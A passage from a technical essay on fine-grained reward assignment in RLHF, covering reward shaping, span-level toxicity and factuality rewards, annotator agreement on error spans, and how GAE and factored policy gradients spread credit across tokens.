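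*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies the theorem to language models with $\gamma = 1$. *Length Value Model* (2026) notes that the guarantee also requires that the potential stay fixed while the policy trains and that the original reward and the shaping term use the same discount factor. The toxicity experiment meets the first requirement because Perspective is a fixed external classifier. Wu and colleagues don't report their value of $\gamma$. With a value below 1, the discounted sentence rewards would no longer add up to the whole-response reward, because a penalty in an early sentence would count for more than the same penalty at the end.

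A consequence of the theorem is less intuitive. Shaping lowers the expected future reward from a state by $\Phi(s)$, whichever token comes next. The advantage of a token is the difference between the expected reward after choosing it, $Q(s,a)$, and the expected reward before the choice, $V(s)$. Both fall by the same amount, so

$$A'(s,a) = \big(Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)\big) - \big(V(s) - \Phi(s)\big) = A(s,a).$$

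*RED* (2024) uses this identity to argue that shaping leaves the direction of the policy gradient unchanged. If PPO used exact advantages, moving the toxicity rewards to the sentences would therefore make no difference. A token that made an abusive sentence more likely would be penalized equally in both versions, even if it came two sentences earlier.

In practice PPO estimates the advantages from a limited number of samples and an imperfect value function, so the placement of rewards can help. Klassen notes that learning is easy when the potential is close to the optimal value function, because little is left to learn. A running toxicity score is a reasonable forecast of the final one. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for learners that keep an estimate $Q$ for each action, shaping produces the same updates as starting from different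 initial estimates. On this view, the sentence rewards help the learner work out sooner which sentence was at fault. Earlier tokens keep the credit due to them, but the penalty isn't confined to that sentence, so the sentence rewards satisfy only part of the third premise.

### How much placement helped

The head start was large in the experiment. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each test prompt, took the highest toxicity among the four, and averaged these maximums over the prompts. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when another language model assigns the text high probability.

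| | Maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-response reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence rewards lowered toxicity by 0.111, compared with 0.062 for the whole-response reward, and hardly affected fluency. They also reduced toxicity faster during training. GeDi and DExperts, two methods that steer the model while it generates, had toxicity scores of 0.154 and 0.136, with perplexities above 22. The figures are averages over three runs.

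The comparison is flawed because the two versions used different drift penalties, which only the appendix shows. Wu and colleagues tuned each version separately and ended with a penalty of 0.3 for the whole-response reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. They report that a stronger penalty leads to higher toxicity and lower perplexity, so the weaker penalty may account for part of the reduction in toxicity. It can't account for the better fluency, since it should have made fluency worse. The parameter $\lambda$, which governs how PPO estimates advantages, also differed. Perspective supplied both the training reward and the test score, so some of the measured improvement may reflect quirks of the classifier, although this applies to both versions. The 48-token limit on continuations allows only two or three sentences of ordinary length, so the experiment provides little evidence about long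 responses.

Sentence rewards also require a query to Perspective for every sentence, which a comparison by training steps leaves out. Counting such overhead can change which reward performs better. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) studied a reward that scores each reasoning step by sampling continuations from it, and these continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reward beat standard GRPO when both had the same number of updates but ended 14.3 percentage points behind when both had the same number of tokens. The toxicity rewards need no extra generated text, so their overhead is much smaller. For the question-answering task, Wu and colleagues reported that using three reward models added roughly 1% to training time.

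*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used a language model to critique the output and turned the critique into additional rewards. This method beat fine-grained RLHF on the same task, in both toxicity and text quality. But the critic adds information of its own, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of where the rewards are placed.

### Question answering with three criteria

Only the question-answering experiment combines criteria. The span rewards in the toxicity experiment redistribute an existing total, whereas the relevance and factuality scores of +1 and −1 define a new total, which grows with every error-free span the model adds. These scores are therefore not a form of shaping, and they resemble the cyclist's bonus more than a potential.

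Wu and colleagues compared fine-grained RLHF with the initial T5 model, with PPO on the overall-preference model, and with a T5 model trained to imitate human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions. The same group of workers judged answers to 200 test questions. They found fewer factual errors with fine-grained RLHF than with any alternative. Fine-grained RLHF also produced fewer relevance errors than PPO on the overall-preference model, which produced more of them than the initial model did.

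Workers judged the fine-grained answer more complete than the preference-trained one in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5% and equally complete in 71%. On 200 questions that is 39 wins and 19 losses, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The overall comparison was closer, with workers rating the fine-grained answer better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equal in 45%. If these percentages also refer to 200 questions, they mean 61 wins and 49 losses, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The evidence that fine-grained RLHF reduces particular kinds of error is therefore stronger than the evidence that people prefer its answers overall. However, the baseline was trained directly on overall preferences, and fine-grained RLHF at least matched it on that measure.

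The automatic scores support the same conclusion. The relevance and factuality columns give the share of sub-sentences and sentences, respectively, that the reward models classify as free of errors. The completeness column gives the average score from the completeness reward model.

| | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial T5 model | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Imitation of all human answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |
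| Preference training | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Fine-grained RLHF | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |

Fine-grained RLHF was trained with the same three reward models, which gives it an advantage on this test. Even so, its relevance score is no higher than the initial model's. Training with a local relevance reward only prevented the decline that preference training caused. The four models' answers overlap with the human-written ones about equally, with ROUGE scores of 49 to 50.

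Placement is only one of several differences between fine-grained RLHF and the preference baseline:

| | Preference training | Fine-grained RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | which answer is better overall | which errors each answer contains |
| Reward models | one | three |
| Placement | the last token | the end of each sub-sentence and sentence, and the last token |
| Drift penalty $\beta$ | 0.2 | 0.3 |
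| $\lambda$ | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Any of these could have produced the improvement. The preference model's accuracy is a strong candidate by itself, because it ranked only 57.2% of pairs correctly and PPO cannot learn much from such an unreliable signal. The researchers also searched for criterion weights that let all three scores rise during training, and a single reward model has no such weights to adjust.

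To isolate the effect of where the reward is placed, one could train with the same three reward models but add up their scores over the whole response and put the total on the last token. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include such a run. Wu and colleagues say only that their method does better "potentially due to more specific and localized training signals", which leaves open whether the improvement came from the specific criteria or the local placement.

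### What happens to one criterion when another changes

If local rewards separated the criteria well, a change to one criterion's reward should have little effect on the others. Wu and colleagues varied the weight on relevance and kept the weights for factuality and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3. On the test set, they found large effects:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
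|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.6 |

As the weight on relevance fell, answers became less relevant but more factual and complete, and their length grew by almost half. The researchers attribute this to the relevance reward model, which penalizes background information, so a high weight favours short, direct answers. Such answers omit more and contain more factual errors, because they include fewer sentences copied from the passages, and copied sentences are usually correct.

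The balance between the criteria is sensitive to their weights. Suppose the model is about to add a true sentence of background information that consists of two sub-sentences, both of which the relevance model will classify as irrelevant. The sentence gets 0.5 for factuality and loses twice the relevance weight, which gives −0.3 with a weight of 0.4, −0.1 with a weight of 0.3 and +0.1 with a weight of 0.2. A small change in one weight can therefore determine whether adding the sentence raises or lowers the total reward, before counting any effect on completeness. Placing the rewards precisely doesn't remove this sensitivity, because all the criteria affect the same decision to continue or stop.

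Wu and colleagues also removed each reward model in turn and measured the results on the development set:

| Reward models in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (initial model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 96.7 |
| all three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 101.8 |
| without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179.3 |
| without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78.1 |
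| without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 93.9 |

Without the relevance reward model, the answers became very long because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward model, factuality fell to 0.640, below the initial model's 0.735, so training on relevance and completeness alone made the answers less factual. For example, when asked how much it cost to raise the wreck of the *Costa Concordia*, the model trained without a factuality reward answered about $2 billion, which in the passage is the total cost of the disaster, including compensation to victims and scrapping.

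On their project page, Wu and colleagues write that the reward models "both complement and compete with each other". Removing any one of the three lowered factuality, which shows that they complement each other. The competition is clearest between relevance and completeness. Early in training, relevance rose for about 250 steps while completeness fell, and then both trends reversed until the scores settled. Factuality rose throughout. Later researchers have used these reward models to study trade-offs directly. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) treats them as separate objectives for a method that learns from preference pairs, and *Bone Soups* (2025) examines them two at a time with a method that merges models.

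Some of this competition would exist under any training method, since an answer cannot both include background information and leave it out. Placing the rewards locally may still have made the competition milder than it would have been with one summed score. Testing this would require repeating the weight changes with the same three scores summed at the last token, then comparing how much the scores on the other criteria changed.

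## Which criteria can be tied to a span

The first two premises are that each criterion's verdict depends on identifiable tokens, and that different criteria depend on different tokens. These premises hold for some faults but not others, even within one criterion. For example, a false date and a misleading omission are both failures of factuality, but only the date can be tied to specific tokens.

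### Where a fault shows, what caused it and what would mend it

"The tokens responsible for an error" can mean three different things. Take this answer to the question of why dough rises:

> Bread dough rises for three reasons. Yeast gives off gas. Gluten traps the gas. Salt makes the dough lighter than air.

The last sentence is false, partly because the word "three" committed the model to a third reason when it had only two. An editor could fix the answer by replacing the last sentence with a true reason, or by deleting it and changing "three" to "two".

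A scorer marks where a fault is visible, but training should make the choices that led to the fault less likely. A corrected version of the text marks the words that were changed, which reflect only one way to fix the fault. For a simple factual error, the visible fault, its cause and the correction may all fall on the same word, but developers can't rely on that.

Research on machine translation shows that the words changed in a correction are not always errors. Some datasets take their error labels from post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's output. *MLQE-PE* (2020) tags a word OK if the translator kept it and BAD if the translator deleted or replaced it. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021) argues that BAD words need not be errors, because one correction can involve several related words. In German, for example, replacing a masculine noun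 with a feminine one also changes its article. When experts marked errors directly in Romanian–English and Estonian–English translations, they marked considerably fewer words than post-editing had flagged in the same translations. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) inspected corrections and found that editors also change text that has nothing wrong with it. A reward that penalized every corrected word would therefore penalize many words that are not errors.

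### Five kinds of fault

Faults differ in how much of the response a scorer must read to detect them:

| Kind | Example | What the verdict depends on | How to mend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | a false date, a slur | one word or phrase | change the phrase |
| Relational | a repetition, a contradiction | two passages | change either passage |
| Absent | a missing warning | no particular tokens | add text |
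| Global | wrong language, tone or length | most of the response | rewrite most of it |
| Emergent | true sentences that mislead together | the combination | reorder the sentences or add context |

**Local faults** fit the first premise best, though even they can be ambiguous. "The First World War ended in 1945" becomes true if the year changes to 1918 or if "First" changes to "Second". The order of generation favours blaming the year, because the model had already written "First" when it chose the year. But if the user had asked about the Second World War, the mistake was "First". A very short answer such as "1945" makes a claim only when read with its question, so *TriQua* (2026), a method for checking factuality, allows the checker to combine the two. Needing the prompt is compatible with the premise, because the prompt is the same whatever the model writes.

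The number of claims in a sentence is less clear. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, which could count as one fact or three. It also cites a comparison in which different methods of splitting biographies into claims found averages of between 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography. If every true claim earned the same reward, the choice of method could raise the total for the same text by 63%.

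A slur is easy to find, but whether it is toxic depends on how the writer uses it. A sentence explaining why a word is offensive may have to contain the word. In *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, a competition to find the toxic parts of online comments, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) note that words that make one comment toxic can appear in another that isn't.

**Relational faults** involve two passages, and a span penalty has to be placed on one of them. For a repetition, the second copy is the easy choice, because nothing was wrong until it appeared. Software can still pick the wrong copy. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had language models quote each error and give its position. For every model, at least 80% of the positions failed to match the quotation. They fixed this by searching for the quoted text and taking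 the first match. That search would put the penalty for a verbatim repetition on the first copy.

Contradictions are harder to tie to a span. If a response gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 90 °C and later as 100 °C, a rule that always penalizes the later passage would penalize the correct one. A factuality scorer can identify the wrong passage here, but not when a character in a story has blue eyes in one chapter and green eyes in the next.

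**Omissions** leave no text to mark. The marking interface in *Correct Me If You Can* had no way to record an omitted word. In the instructions reproduced in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators instead mark an artificial word, "[MISSING]". *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance* (2022) describes a task in which a system also tags the gaps between words, so missing text at least gets a position.

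Neither device gives training a token to reinforce, because the model never generated the missing text. If the missing text has only one proper place, as a required closing tag does, training can penalize the token that the model wrote there instead. This raises the probability of every alternative in proportion to how probable it already was, so a tag that the model almost never writes gains almost nothing. The penalty does not suit a missing safety warning, which could have gone in many places where the tokens the model wrote were not mistakes.

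**Global faults** can be easy to recognize, even though no span contains them. Almaghout and colleagues examined translations from English into Egyptian Arabic and estimated that 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Human annotators consistently scored such translations zero, and agreement on their scores was above 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Four language models gave the same translations high scores for accuracy, although they were prompted to give zero for the wrong variant.

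A fault that shows throughout a response may be caused by only part of it. If a response is in the wrong language, nearly every word is wrong, but the first few words probably cause most of the fault, since a model tends to continue in the language it began in. A response gets too long because the model continues at points where it could have stopped. Spreading the penalty evenly gives the tokens at those points no more weight than any others.

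A scorer that reads one sentence at a time misses **emergent faults**. In an example from *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice answers that she saw him in the cafeteria. If she also saw Jim leave, her answer is true but still deceives Bob. To correct it, she would have to add that he left, so this fault is also an omission.

A long text can tell a false story even when each of its claims is correct. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark made from summaries of television episodes and books. A language model rewrites each correct summary so that it tells a different story, though the individual claims are still correct. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls it natural to evaluate a long statement by checking each claim individually. On MontageLie, an accurate checker of that kind would reward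 every sentence of the false story. Harm can emerge in the same way, when individually harmless facts become dangerous once someone combines them for a purpose.

Most criteria include several of these kinds. Factuality covers false dates, contradictions, missing caveats and misleading arrangements of true sentences. Harm covers insults, missing warnings and dangerous combinations. A developer therefore can't classify a whole criterion as local. A span reward for factuality penalizes false dates but not misleading arrangements, which could make the model relatively more likely to produce them.

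### One sentence, three criteria

The second premise also requires different faults to fall on different tokens. Suppose a user asks what to do with leftover bread dough, and the response includes "Raw dough is a safe treat for dogs." The sentence is relevant, but it is false and harmful because raw yeast dough can make a dog seriously ill. With scores of +1 or −1 and equal weights, each of its tokens gets +1 for relevance, −1 for factuality and −1 for harm, for a total of −1.

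Shorter spans don't separate factuality from harm here. The word "safe" makes the sentence both false and harmful, and changing it to "dangerous" would fix both problems. This overlap matters little, since both criteria penalise the same word. The overlap with relevance is worse because relevance contributes a positive reward while the other two contribute negative ones. If relevance had a weight of 3, the total would be +1, and a harmful falsehood would be rewarded for answering the question.

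The amount of overlap also depends on how the developers define the scores. If a scorer gives −1 to spans with a fault and 0 to the rest, its criterion affects only the faulty spans. If it gives +1 to the rest, as in fine-grained RLHF, the criterion affects every token.

Annotated data can make faults look more separate than they are. For example, 30 of 100 off-topic sentences might also be false. If annotators may give each sentence only one label and check relevance first, they will record 100 relevance errors, no factual errors and no overlap. They would record the same thing however many of the sentences were false, because the rule prevents them from recording both faults. Wu and colleagues gave their workers a very similar rule.

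Annotation protocols differ on whether spans may overlap. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared people with language models on three tasks. Spans could not overlap when annotators marked major and minor errors in translations. They could overlap when annotators marked errors in texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts, or propaganda techniques in news articles. Among the models' mistakes, Kasner and colleagues list explanations that covered only part of a span with several issues, so some spans do have more than one issue. To measure how common these spans are, researchers could have separate annotators check the whole text for one criterion each, then count the tokens that more than one annotator marked.

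### How well annotators agree on spans

Even a local fault is useful for training only if a person or a model can find it reliably. Marking spans is harder than labelling ready-made sentences because annotators must decide both whether there is an error and where it begins and ends. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this a unitizing task.

Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on two public sets of translations. Professional annotators marked the first set using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which requires a category and a severity for each error, and the second using Error Span Annotation (ESA), which requires only a severity. The numbers below are F1 scores, which are 1 when two annotators' marks match completely and 0 when none match. "Any overlap" counts two spans as a match if they share at least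 one character.

| | Two people | A person and a language model |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| MQM, by character | 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| ESA, any overlap | 0.45 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| ESA, by character | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| ESA, missing text | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.15 |

The ranges cover Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Two ran with reasoning switched off and one with little reasoning, so these may not be the best results available. Still, Almaghout and colleagues cite a similar gap in the 2025 shared task on translation metrics, where the best automatic systems reached a character F1 of 9–13%, compared with 47% for people.

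Most of the disagreement between annotators in the MQM data seems to be about whether there is an error at all, and no choice of span length can remove that. Differences in boundaries also lower agreement. If one annotator marks tokens 5 to 8 of a sentence and another marks tokens 7 to 12, they share two tokens, and the F1 score is 2 × 2 / (4 + 6) = 0.4, although both found an error in the same place. If most disagreements were like this, counting any overlap as a match would bring the score close to 1, but it raises the score only from 0.43 to 0.51. Roughly half of the spans that one person marked did not overlap with anything the other had marked.

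Agreement also varies by type of error, but it isn't always higher for more local errors. Between two people, it was 0.37 on mistranslations, 0.08 on inconsistencies and zero on register (level of formality). Rare categories tend to score low, but garbled characters reached 0.28 despite being even rarer than register errors. Grammar and spelling errors are about as local as errors get, yet they scored only 0.18 and 0.14, well below omissions at 0.36. Translators can find an omission by comparing the translation with the source text, but someone judging a chatbot's answer usually has no such text.

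Annotators agree more on which words are toxic than on which spans to mark in translations. For the SemEval competition, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had up to seven raters highlight the words that made each comment toxic. Average character-level agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on samples of up to 1,000. When annotators mark only a small share of the text, kappa is close to F1, so these values are roughly comparable with the F1 of 0.43 for translations.

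Two features of the task made agreement easier. Earlier raters had already judged every comment toxic, so annotators mostly had to locate the toxicity. Most of the marked spans were also single words such as "stupid" and "idiot". A simple word list reached an F1 of 65.0%, not far below the best system's 70.8%.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues kept only the characters that a majority of raters had marked, and raters could also tick a box if the whole comment was toxic or if none of it was. A comment with no marked span might therefore mean that the whole comment was toxic, that raters doubted it was toxic at all, or that they disagreed about the boundaries. One comment that calls its target a "despicable piece of trash" has no toxic span in the final data. Other comments were toxic in subtle ways, with no obviously toxic words. Systems had difficulty with comments that had no marked span, and many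 marked something anyway. A span scorer that did the same would assign a location to a fault that has none.

The data-to-text task in Kasner and colleagues' study is the closest to factuality, since many of its errors are statements that the data contradict or can't confirm. The researchers examined 108 annotations by paid crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. They judged 49 correct, 31 incorrect and 17 right about the problem but wrong about its category, with the rest partly correct or undecidable. The models did about as well, with 49.5% of their annotations correct across this task and the propaganda task, and 56.4% for models that reason before answering. (The researchers made these judgements themselves, with one person per annotation.)

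Even the correct model annotations overlapped with the human ones on only 24% of characters, or 51% if the category didn't have to match. The overlap is low partly because each annotator can find real errors that others overlook. The increase from 24% to 51% is relevant to the second premise because it means people and models often marked the same words but assigned them to different criteria.

### Rewards for tokens, sentences and whole responses

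A token-level reward applies only to the tokens that were marked, but some boundary errors hardly matter. If only "trash" is marked in "piece of trash", for example, the penalty still makes the whole phrase less likely. Marks that include neighbouring words do more harm. If the extra words vary at random, the errors average out over many responses and only make training noisier. If a scorer always includes the same harmless word, the model learns to avoid that word.

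Missed faults and false alarms are more serious, and the agreement figures suggest that they are common. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) had 42 professional translators correct machine translations with suspected errors highlighted, and found only modest differences between human-made and automatic highlights. But a policy gradient update applies every penalty, whereas a translator can ignore a bad highlight. Developers could reduce the effect of these errors by weighting each token's penalty by the share of raters who marked it. A word marked by three of seven raters would then get 43% of the penalty, instead of none under a majority vote.

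Disagreement about span boundaries matters less when rewards are assigned to whole sentences, and Wu and colleagues chose their span lengths for that reason. But most of the penalty can then fall on words that are not at fault. In the SemEval test data, the average toxic span was about eight characters long, much shorter than an ordinary sentence. A longer span is also more likely to contain faults under several criteria. Longer spans therefore make the first premise easier to satisfy and the second harder.

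Merging criteria involves a similar trade, since it can make the labels more reliable but leaves the merged criteria sharing one reward, which span rewards were supposed to avoid. In *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018), a study of translation from English to Croatian, annotators agreed more on whether a sentence contained any error than on which specific error it contained. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), which presents a scheme for marking errors in machine-written text, encourages researchers to fall back on coarser categories. Confusing two categories matters less if the developers add the scores with equal weights, since a factual error that the scorer labels irrelevant still lowers the reward for its tokens by 1. It does matter if the weights differ or if training standardizes each criterion separately.

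A whole-response reward isn't automatically more reliable, even though it has no boundaries to get wrong. In Almaghout and colleagues' MQM data, two people's agreement on which segments were error-free had an F1 of only 0.10, probably because the segments were long and the annotators disagreed about minor faults. Agreement on overall scores was also mostly below 0.667, the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports agreement of 0.21 to 0.54 for segments (kappa) and 0.44 to 0.88 for spans (Krippendorff's alpha), but because the measures differ, these figures don't show that spans are more reliable. The clearest case for scoring the whole response is a fault like the wrong variety of Arabic, because people agreed on it almost perfectly and dividing the response into spans would add nothing.

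## Which tokens receive the credit for a span's reward

The third premise could still fail even if a scorer marked every fault correctly and no two faults shared a sentence. In reinforcement learning, any choice may affect what happens later, so the usual algorithms credit each token with the rewards that follow it as well as its own. A span's reward therefore also goes to the tokens before the span.

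In the dough example, suppose each of the three penalties of −1 is placed on the last token of the faulty sentence. With no discounting and a value function that outputs zero everywhere, a token's advantage is the sum of all rewards from its position to the end:

| Sentence | Whole-response reward | Sentence rewards, passed back in full | Strict localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast (sound) | −3 | −3 | 0 |
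| Temperature (false) | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Paris (off topic) | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Insult | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The sentence about yeast receives the same total penalty as it would under a whole-response reward. Sentence rewards spare only the tokens that come after a fault, which removes 30 of the 90 misplaced token penalties. The other 60 remain because they fall on tokens before the fault. How many tokens a penalty reaches therefore depends on where the fault occurs. The insult comes last, so its penalty reaches all forty tokens, but it would have reached only ten if the model had opened with the insult.

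### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO implementations rarely pass rewards back in full. Most use generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) and which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the canonical choice in modern systems. It starts with a prediction error for each token,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

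where $r_t$ is the reward on token $t$, $V_t$ is the forecast of future reward just before that token, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The error is negative when the outlook is worse after the token than before it. The advantage adds up the errors from token $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink at each step:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

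The developer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of choice the backup depth, or how far reward information travels back through the sequence. At $\lambda = 0$, a token's advantage is only its own prediction error. At $\lambda = 1$, with no discounting, it is the sum of all later rewards minus the forecast.

With a value function of zero, each prediction error equals the reward on that token. Take $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the value of $\lambda$ that Wu and colleagues used for fine-grained question answering. The last token of the yeast sentence comes 10, 20 and 30 tokens before the three penalties, so its advantage is

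$$-(0.95^{10} + 0.95^{20} + 0.95^{30}) \approx -(0.60 + 0.36 + 0.21) = -1.17.$$

That penalty is larger than the −1 that the last token of the insult receives. The first token of the yeast sentence gets −0.74. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the last token of the yeast sentence would get −2.46, which is closer to the earlier −3.

A smaller $\lambda$ would pass less of the penalty back to the yeast sentence, but the decay depends only on distance in tokens, not on which words caused the error. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight halves about every 13 or 14 tokens. A word that commits the answer to a falsehood 100 tokens later would get 0.6% of the penalty, while a word just before the falsehood would get nearly all of it, even if it did nothing to cause the error.

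### What an accurate value function would remove

A value function of zero is a bad case, because an accurate one subtracts the penalties that the model was expected to incur anyway. Suppose each of the last three sentences has a 50% chance of containing its fault, whatever the model wrote before. The correct forecast throughout the yeast sentence is then −1.5. If all three faults occur and $\lambda = 1$, each token of that sentence gets −3 − (−1.5) = −1.5. If none occurs, each gets +1.5. The average over many responses is zero, so the undeserved penalty becomes noise.

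A lower $\lambda$ reduces the noise as well. Suppose each fault becomes apparent only at the last token of its sentence. Then each prediction error there is −0.5 instead of −1, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ the advantage of −1.17 shrinks to −0.59. At $\lambda = 0$ the yeast sentence gets an advantage of zero, because the forecast doesn't change while the model writes it.

An accurate forecast also preserves credit for earlier tokens that affect a later reward. If the yeast sentence had ended with "as every baker in France knows", and the phrase had raised the chance of the remark about Paris from 50% to 80%, the forecast would have dropped by 0.3 within the phrase. The phrase's tokens would share that penalty, and the rest of the sentence would get none. This credit assignment satisfies the third premise and needs no span boundaries beyond the scorer's.

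Such forecasts are hard to learn. Pavlenko and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the variety of texts a value function must evaluate and the small amount of data for each prompt. *VinePPO* (2024) compared PPO's value network with estimates made by sampling continuations from intermediate points in a response. The network's accuracy started low and rose to 65% during training, while the sampled estimates stayed between 70% and 90%. The network was also less accurate on the later steps of a solution. *VinePPO* suggests that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memorization, while later steps are more diverse.

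Sampled continuations give better forecasts but require far more computation, as the experiment on reasoning-step rewards in an earlier section showed. If the value function is inaccurate, a low $\lambda$ carries its forecast errors directly into the advantages. Practitioners therefore compromise on an intermediate $\lambda$, which leaves sound sentences with part of the penalty for later faults.

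### When a reward can stay inside its span

Strict localization avoids the forecasting problem because it credits each span's reward only to the tokens in that span. But it ignores earlier tokens that helped cause the reward, and their effect can be large, as in the answer that opens with "Bread dough rises for three reasons".

Suppose a model writes that it will give three reasons in half of its answers and two in the other half. It then generates a false reason in 80% of the answers with "three" and 10% of those with "two", and a false reason receives a penalty of 1. The expected penalty is 0.45 before the model generates the number, 0.8 after "three" and 0.1 after "two". The exact advantages are therefore −0.35 for "three" and +0.35 for "two". If the factuality penalty applies only to the tokens of the false sentence, both numbers receive an advantage of zero. Training can still discourage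 the false sentence, but the penalty provides no signal that favors "two" over "three".

As noted earlier, such a cut loses nothing only if earlier tokens don't affect the span's expected score. To put this exactly, let $\bar R_k$ be the expected reward of span $k$ given the text so far. If $\bar R_k$ is the same whichever token the model chooses at position $t$, that reward adds nothing to the token's average gradient:

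$$\sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \bar R_k = \bar R_k\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = 0.$$

The reward drops out of the expected gradient for the same reason that a baseline does. The condition also rules out indirect influence through the text the model writes later.

Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh (2021), in *Factored Policy Gradients*, prove a general result of this kind for actions with several components. They use a diagram called an influence network to link each component to the rewards it affects. Suppose component $a_1$ affects rewards 1 and 2, while $a_2$ affects only reward 2. The update for $a_2$ can then leave out reward 1 without biasing the gradient, but the update for $a_1$ must include both rewards. If the developer wrongly deletes a link, the gradient is biased and training may miss the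 best policy.

Their components are parts of one action, such as the settings of several traffic lights, and the policy draws each part independently. A language model instead chooses each token in view of all the earlier ones. An influence network for text would need a link wherever an early token changes what the model writes later. In running prose, nearly every token would have a link, often a weak one, to every later span. Strictly unbiased cuts are therefore rare in text, but a biased cut may still be worth making if it removes enough noise. In the example with three independent faults, passing all the penalties back adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.87 to every token of the yeast sentence and no information about that sentence.

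Spooner and colleagues found that accepting some bias to reduce noise can improve training. They trained a policy to control traffic lights on a three-by-three grid, updating each light using only the delays on streets connected to it. This probably biases the updates, since a queue at one junction can spread to the next. Training was still faster, and the final policy was better than one trained on the delays of the whole network. On a larger grid, they added back the delays around more distant lights, and performance fell each time the radius grew. They suggest that with a fixed step size, noisy gradients prevent training from settling close to the optimum, so a small bias can do less harm than the noise it replaces.

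Traffic is a favourable case because a traffic light's influence fades with distance. In text, a single word such as "three" can determine what a sentence says many lines later.

### Cuts inside language model responses

In *SLCA-GRPO*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried deliberately separating the credit for an assistant's calls to software tools from the credit for its summary of the results for the user. In one of their examples, a user asks where an order is. The model calls the order-history tool instead of the order-status tool, but its summary is correct because the history happens to include the delivery status. A summed reward can reinforce the wrong call because the summary is good. In another example, the model makes the right calls but misreads the refund policy, and a summed reward can penalize the calls.

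Their method computes the advantage for tool tokens from only the tool-use score, and the advantage for summary tokens from only the summary score. They acknowledge that tool calls also affect final answers, but accept the bias from ignoring this effect because they assume the tool score is informative enough and less noisy. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method beat GRPO with the summed score by 2.53 percentage points on held-out tasks from the training dataset, by 1.36 points on a function-calling leaderboard, and by 9.15 points on a benchmark of customer-service conversations.

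Both versions used the same data and scores, but the method also standardizes the two scores separately before assigning them, so withholding the summary score from the tool tokens may not account for the whole gain. The setting also suits this change, because tool calls have their own detailed score, which already reflects most of what a good summary needs from them. The tool tokens therefore lose little without the summary score.

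Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, warn that strictly separate rewards might lead a model to perfect its intermediate steps and neglect the final answer. They trained a model to answer questions about the spatial layout of images. It first describes the objects with their positions and depths, then reasons about them, then answers, with tags around each part. The tokens of the description and the reasoning get a mixture,

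$$\hat A = \alpha\, A_{\text{local}} + (1 - \alpha)\, A_{\text{outcome}},$$

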